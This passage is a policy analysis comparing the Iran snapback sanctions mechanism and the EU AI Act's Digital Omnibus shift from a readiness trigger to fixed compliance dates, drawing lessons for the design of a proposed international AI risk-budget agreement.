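In the last stage, the remaining UN provisions were due to end ten years after Adoption Day under the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015). But SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, explains that there was a safeguard: the earlier sanctions would return if Iran seriously failed to keep its commitments. Any country still in the deal could start this process by notifying the Security Council. The sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote.

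France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice on 28 August 2025, about two months after Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. The Council did not vote to continue the relief, and the UN sanctions returned on 28 September, less than three weeks before they would have ended for good. Because the earlier sanctions were back in force, the condition for Termination Day was not met. Iran, Russia and China rejected the process as invalid and maintained that the resolution had expired on 18 October as planned.

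A permanent member can normally veto Security Council sanctions. Under this rule a veto could only help to restore them, so Russia and China could not use theirs to protect Iran. Disagreement would also bring the restrictions back, whereas under Finke's proposal it could end them. An AI agreement could let any major member restore the limits by presenting evidence of cheating, unless the others agreed to keep them lifted. A member could abuse this power to hold back a rival, so the agreement would need some standard for the evidence.

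This kind of safeguard would protect people less well from AI than from a nuclear programme. Sanctions can cut off trade again after years of relief, but if developers had trained a dangerous model while the limits were lifted, restoring the limits would not remove the copies already in circulation. Governments can also disagree about whether restrictions apply even when the procedure is written down in detail, as they did over the Iran sanctions. A country that rejected the restored limits on AI could keep training models during the dispute.

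The date also put pressure on the European governments, whose power to restore the sanctions would have expired with the resolution on 18 October. If they had waited past that date for more evidence or further talks, they would have lost that power. Russia and China proposed a six-month extension, but the Council rejected it. An AI agreement could avoid this pressure if the power to restore its limits outlasted the limits.

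## The EU AI Act: a readiness trigger replaced by fixed dates

The European Union, like OpenAI and Microsoft with their revenue share, considered a milestone with backstop dates and ended up with the dates alone. The EU's milestone would have decided when rules start. Its AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties apply in stages. The most detailed duties cover "high-risk" systems, which are either stand-alone systems with sensitive uses, such as remote biometric identification, or systems embedded in products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. Providers have to meet requirements on data, documentation, human oversight and robustness from 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2027 for embedded ones.

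Companies had expected to rely on harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the request of the European Commission, which proposes EU laws. If a company follows these standards, regulators presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirements. The standards body Danish Standards explains in *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* that the standards are meant to turn those requirements into concrete processes and workflows. By late 2025 the standards were behind schedule, and so was governments' selection of the authorities and testing bodies that would check compliance. The Commission warned that these delays could significantly raise the cost of complying and slow innovation.

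### The Commission's trigger

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The high-risk duties would start after the Commission adopted a decision confirming that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available. Stand-alone systems would have to comply six months after the decision, and embedded systems twelve months after it. If the decision came too late or not at all, the duties would start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for embedded ones.

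These backstop dates would have brought the rules into effect even if nobody had finished the standards, so companies could not have escaped the duties indefinitely. The backstop in Finke's proposed AI agreement would instead lift that agreement's rules.

The milestone was vague. The supporting measures "may include" harmonised standards, common specifications (technical rules the Commission can adopt itself) and Commission guidelines, but the proposal did not specify which of these had to exist or what would make them adequate.

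The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical. Maria Niestadt of the European Parliament's research service reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that some stakeholders disagreed. She points out that the Commission's own guidance requires an assessment when it can choose between policy options. A trigger and a fixed date are two such options, and they give companies different amounts of notice.

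### How the trigger disappeared

The Council, which represents the member states' governments, was the first to remove the trigger. In February 2026 its presidency, then held by Cyprus, circulated a compromise text that deleted the Commission's decision and made the two backstop dates fixed. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) collects 21 member states' comments on this text.

The Council adopted its negotiating position on 13 March, and two committees of the European Parliament adopted theirs five days later. The legal news service Out-Law reported that the provisional deal between the institutions contained the same fixed dates. The final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is dated 8 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties for stand-alone systems would originally have applied.

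The adopted dates are the latest the Commission's proposal would have allowed. Lawmakers could have dropped the trigger and still set earlier dates. Germany, for example, wanted a fixed twelve-month extension for both kinds of system, which would have started the duties for stand-alone systems on 2 August 2027, four months earlier than the final law does.

### Why governments preferred dates

The governments' main argument was legal certainty, meaning that companies should know in advance which rules will apply to them and when. Ireland called fixed, predictable extensions essential for this. Estonia wanted deadlines that were "clear and fixed, rather than flexible". Sweden strongly supported the presidency's dates, and Denmark also supported them and wanted a quick agreement to give companies clarity.

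Germany made the most detailed case. It accepted that companies needed standards before they could comply, and supported the direction of the Commission's idea in principle. But it expected the trigger to add complexity and prolong uncertainty. If the trigger stayed, Germany wanted the law to state the criteria for adequate support. It also wanted member states to have a larger role in the assessment, because their authorities supervise high-risk systems.

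The final law's preamble gives similar reasons for postponing the duties, including late standards and higher costs. It also tells the Commission to have supporting measures ready in time, "to ensure legal certainty and to avoid further delays". It does not explain why the legislators rejected the trigger, so the member states' comments are better evidence on that point.

Time pressure probably mattered too. According to the Council's statement on the final approval, in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, the legislators gave this part of the package "utmost priority" because the August deadline was close. Two dates are easier to agree on quickly than a list of criteria and a procedure for judging them.

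Austria preferred instead to apply the duties on time but delay the penalties. In the meantime, authorities could give companies guidance or order corrections. Poland suggested a similar split for the labelling of AI-generated content, with the duty starting three months before the penalties. This would have required companies to start complying without fining them for mistakes they made while standards were missing.

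### The case for keeping the trigger

Supporters of the trigger argued that companies should not have to comply before they have the tools to do so. Niestadt reports that SMEunited, which represents small businesses, considered it necessary that the duties start only once standards and official guidance were available. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, also supported linking the two. Two telecoms associations, Connect Europe and GSMA, wanted the duties to start a year after the standards were in place.

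This is a serious argument, because a fixed date had just drawn near in the EU before the standards were ready, and that could happen again in 2027. But the Commission's trigger would not have prevented this, because the duties for stand-alone systems would have started on 2 December 2027 under either version, even if the standards were still missing. Only a trigger with no backstop, or with a much later one, could have guaranteed that companies had the standards before their duties began.

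The Commission's trigger could have started the duties earlier. This should have appealed mostly to people who wanted protection from high-risk systems soon. The consumer organisation BEUC worried about the delay, and many of the citizens and non-governmental organisations that responded to the Commission saw no need to change the timetable. Not every industry group wanted the trigger either. CCIA Europe, which represents technology companies, asked for the same fixed dates that the legislators later adopted.

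### If the Commission had declared readiness in September 2026

The table compares the adopted law with what would have happened if the trigger had survived and the Commission had declared adequate support available on 15 September 2026 or on some later dates.

| Date of the Commission's decision | Duties start for stand-alone systems | Duties start for embedded systems |
|---|---|---|
| 15 September 2026 | 15 March 2027 | 15 September 2027 |
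| 15 March 2027 | 15 September 2027 | 15 March 2028 |
| 15 July 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 15 July 2028 |
| No decision | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Adopted law, whatever the Commission decides | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A September decision would have started the duties about eight and a half months earlier for stand-alone systems and ten and a half months earlier for embedded ones. A decision after 2 June 2027 would not have changed the start date for stand-alone systems, because the backstop would have come first.

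Fixed dates make planning easier. Under the adopted law, a company that needs ten months to prepare a new stand-alone system can start as late as 2 February 2027 and still comply on the first day. With a trigger and a September decision, it would have had to start by 15 May 2026, four months before the decision. A cautious company would therefore have had to guess when the Commission would act, and it might have paid for work based on draft standards that later changed.

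The loss of flexibility depends on how likely an early decision was. Suppose there was a 20% chance of a decision on 15 September 2026, a 30% chance of one on 15 March 2027, and a 50% chance of none early enough to start the duties before the backstop date (invented figures). On average, the duties for stand-alone systems would then have started about two and a half months before 2 December 2027, so the legislators would have given up that much protection in return for a known date.

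Some of the loss outlasts the delay, because high-risk systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly. Selling one unit before that date exempts later units of the same model. If a company launches a stand-alone system in November 2027, it can keep selling that design without complying, whereas a September 2026 decision would have required it to comply. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. Spain wanted to extend that deadline to all high-risk systems because it thought the exemption left existing ones without effective oversight.

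A fixed date also lets companies know exactly how long they have to launch under the exemption. The trigger would not have solved this problem, because it would have given them at least six months' notice, but an early decision would have left them less time. A similar exemption in an AI risk budget would be dangerous, because models released before a limit took effect would keep adding to the hazard.

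### Who gains from an early or late declaration

The trigger would have given companies a reason to want the standards finished late. Companies whose experts helped write the standards could have postponed the duties, at least until the backstop, by raising further objections or asking for more drafts. Under a fixed date, companies may have to comply without standards if the work is late, so they have more reason to help finish it, provided they expect the date to hold.

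Once the standards existed, companies that wanted more time could have argued that the standards were inadequate. They had a financial reason to do so, since the Commission estimated that changing the timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. However, a company that had prepared early might have gained from a prompt declaration that caught its competitors unprepared.

The Commission would have faced conflicting pressures. Its promise to make EU rules less burdensome favoured a late declaration. But the support it would have judged included its own guidelines, and it could have declared these adequate to show that it had done its job, even if companies found them too vague to use. Germany's request for published criteria and a role for member states would have reduced this conflict of interest.

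The Commission had already missed its deadline of 2 February 2026 for publishing guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Denmark noticed that the presidency's text would postpone the Commission's duty to publish them along with the companies' duties, and asked for the guidelines at least six months before the high-risk rules applied. The European Parliament and Council left the Commission's duty out of the postponement.

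Fixed dates end the dispute over whether the Commission should declare readiness, but they do not require anyone to finish the standards. The final law sets deadlines for some of the Commission's guidance, including 2 September 2027 for guidance on monitoring systems after they go on sale. That leaves companies with stand-alone systems only three months to use the guidance before their fixed date. Estonia had proposed explicitly requiring the Commission to provide standards and guidelines early enough for companies to adjust before the new dates. The preamble calls for timely support, but the article that sets the dates does not make them conditional on that support.

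### What differs in a risk budget

The EU was deciding when duties should begin, whereas a risk budget needs a rule for when limits should end, so a false declaration has opposite effects in the two cases. If the Commission had declared readiness too early, companies would have faced duties they could not easily meet, and the public would probably have been no less safe. If judges wrongly declare that developers have solved alignment, the limits may end while AI is still dangerous. The preference for certainty over flexibility is therefore easier to justify for the AI Act's start dates than for the end of a risk budget.

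The high-risk rules also address different harms, caused by problems such as bias, inaccurate systems, weak security and a lack of transparency. These problems can ruin lives or even kill people, but most are not catastrophic. If a date is wrong by several months, regulators can still correct faulty systems and courts can compensate some victims. The Omnibus did not postpone the AI Act's separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, which already applied.

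The EU's milestone should also have been much easier to verify than an alignment result, because officials can check whether a standard exists and ask companies whether they can use it. Governments still worried about who would judge adequacy and by what criteria, and those worries would be stronger for a milestone that nobody knows how to test. Since the trigger never operated, the case shows only that governments preferred to avoid the uncertainty, not that the trigger would have failed.

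### Moving a date by amendment

The fixed dates are not fully certain, because the EU has already moved them once. The Omnibus postponed the duties by 16 months for stand-alone systems and 12 months for embedded ones. It took just over eight months to go from proposal to law, and during that time companies could not be sure whether the August 2026 date would change. In February 2026, Finland warned that adding new issues to the negotiations would reduce predictability and delay the amendments' adoption until closer to that date.

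A company that expects the EU to postpone the duties again has less reason to prepare. Suppose, using invented figures, that waiting saves the company 10 if the EU postpones and costs it 40 if the EU does not. Waiting pays only if the company thinks the chance of postponement is above 80%. If it expects lenient enforcement to reduce the cost of being late to 5, the threshold falls to one third. If many companies wait, their lack of preparation becomes an argument for another postponement.

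The fixed dates are still harder to manipulate than the trigger would have been. The Commission could have activated the trigger with a single decision or delayed it by not deciding. Changing the dates requires a proposal and the agreement of both the Parliament and the Council, which gives opponents a chance to object.

The same procedure may be too slow for an AI risk budget. The AI Futures Project moved its Automated Coder forecasts about two years earlier in roughly the time the EU needed to change its dates. A legislature would have to start early to respond to such a change, and the effect of finishing late would depend on what the existing law did on the original date. Had the Omnibus negotiations taken a week longer, the original duties for stand-alone systems would have started to apply, at least until the amendment took effect. If a risk budget's limits lifted automatically on its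 end date, a week's delay would leave developers free to begin the work the legislature was trying to restrict.
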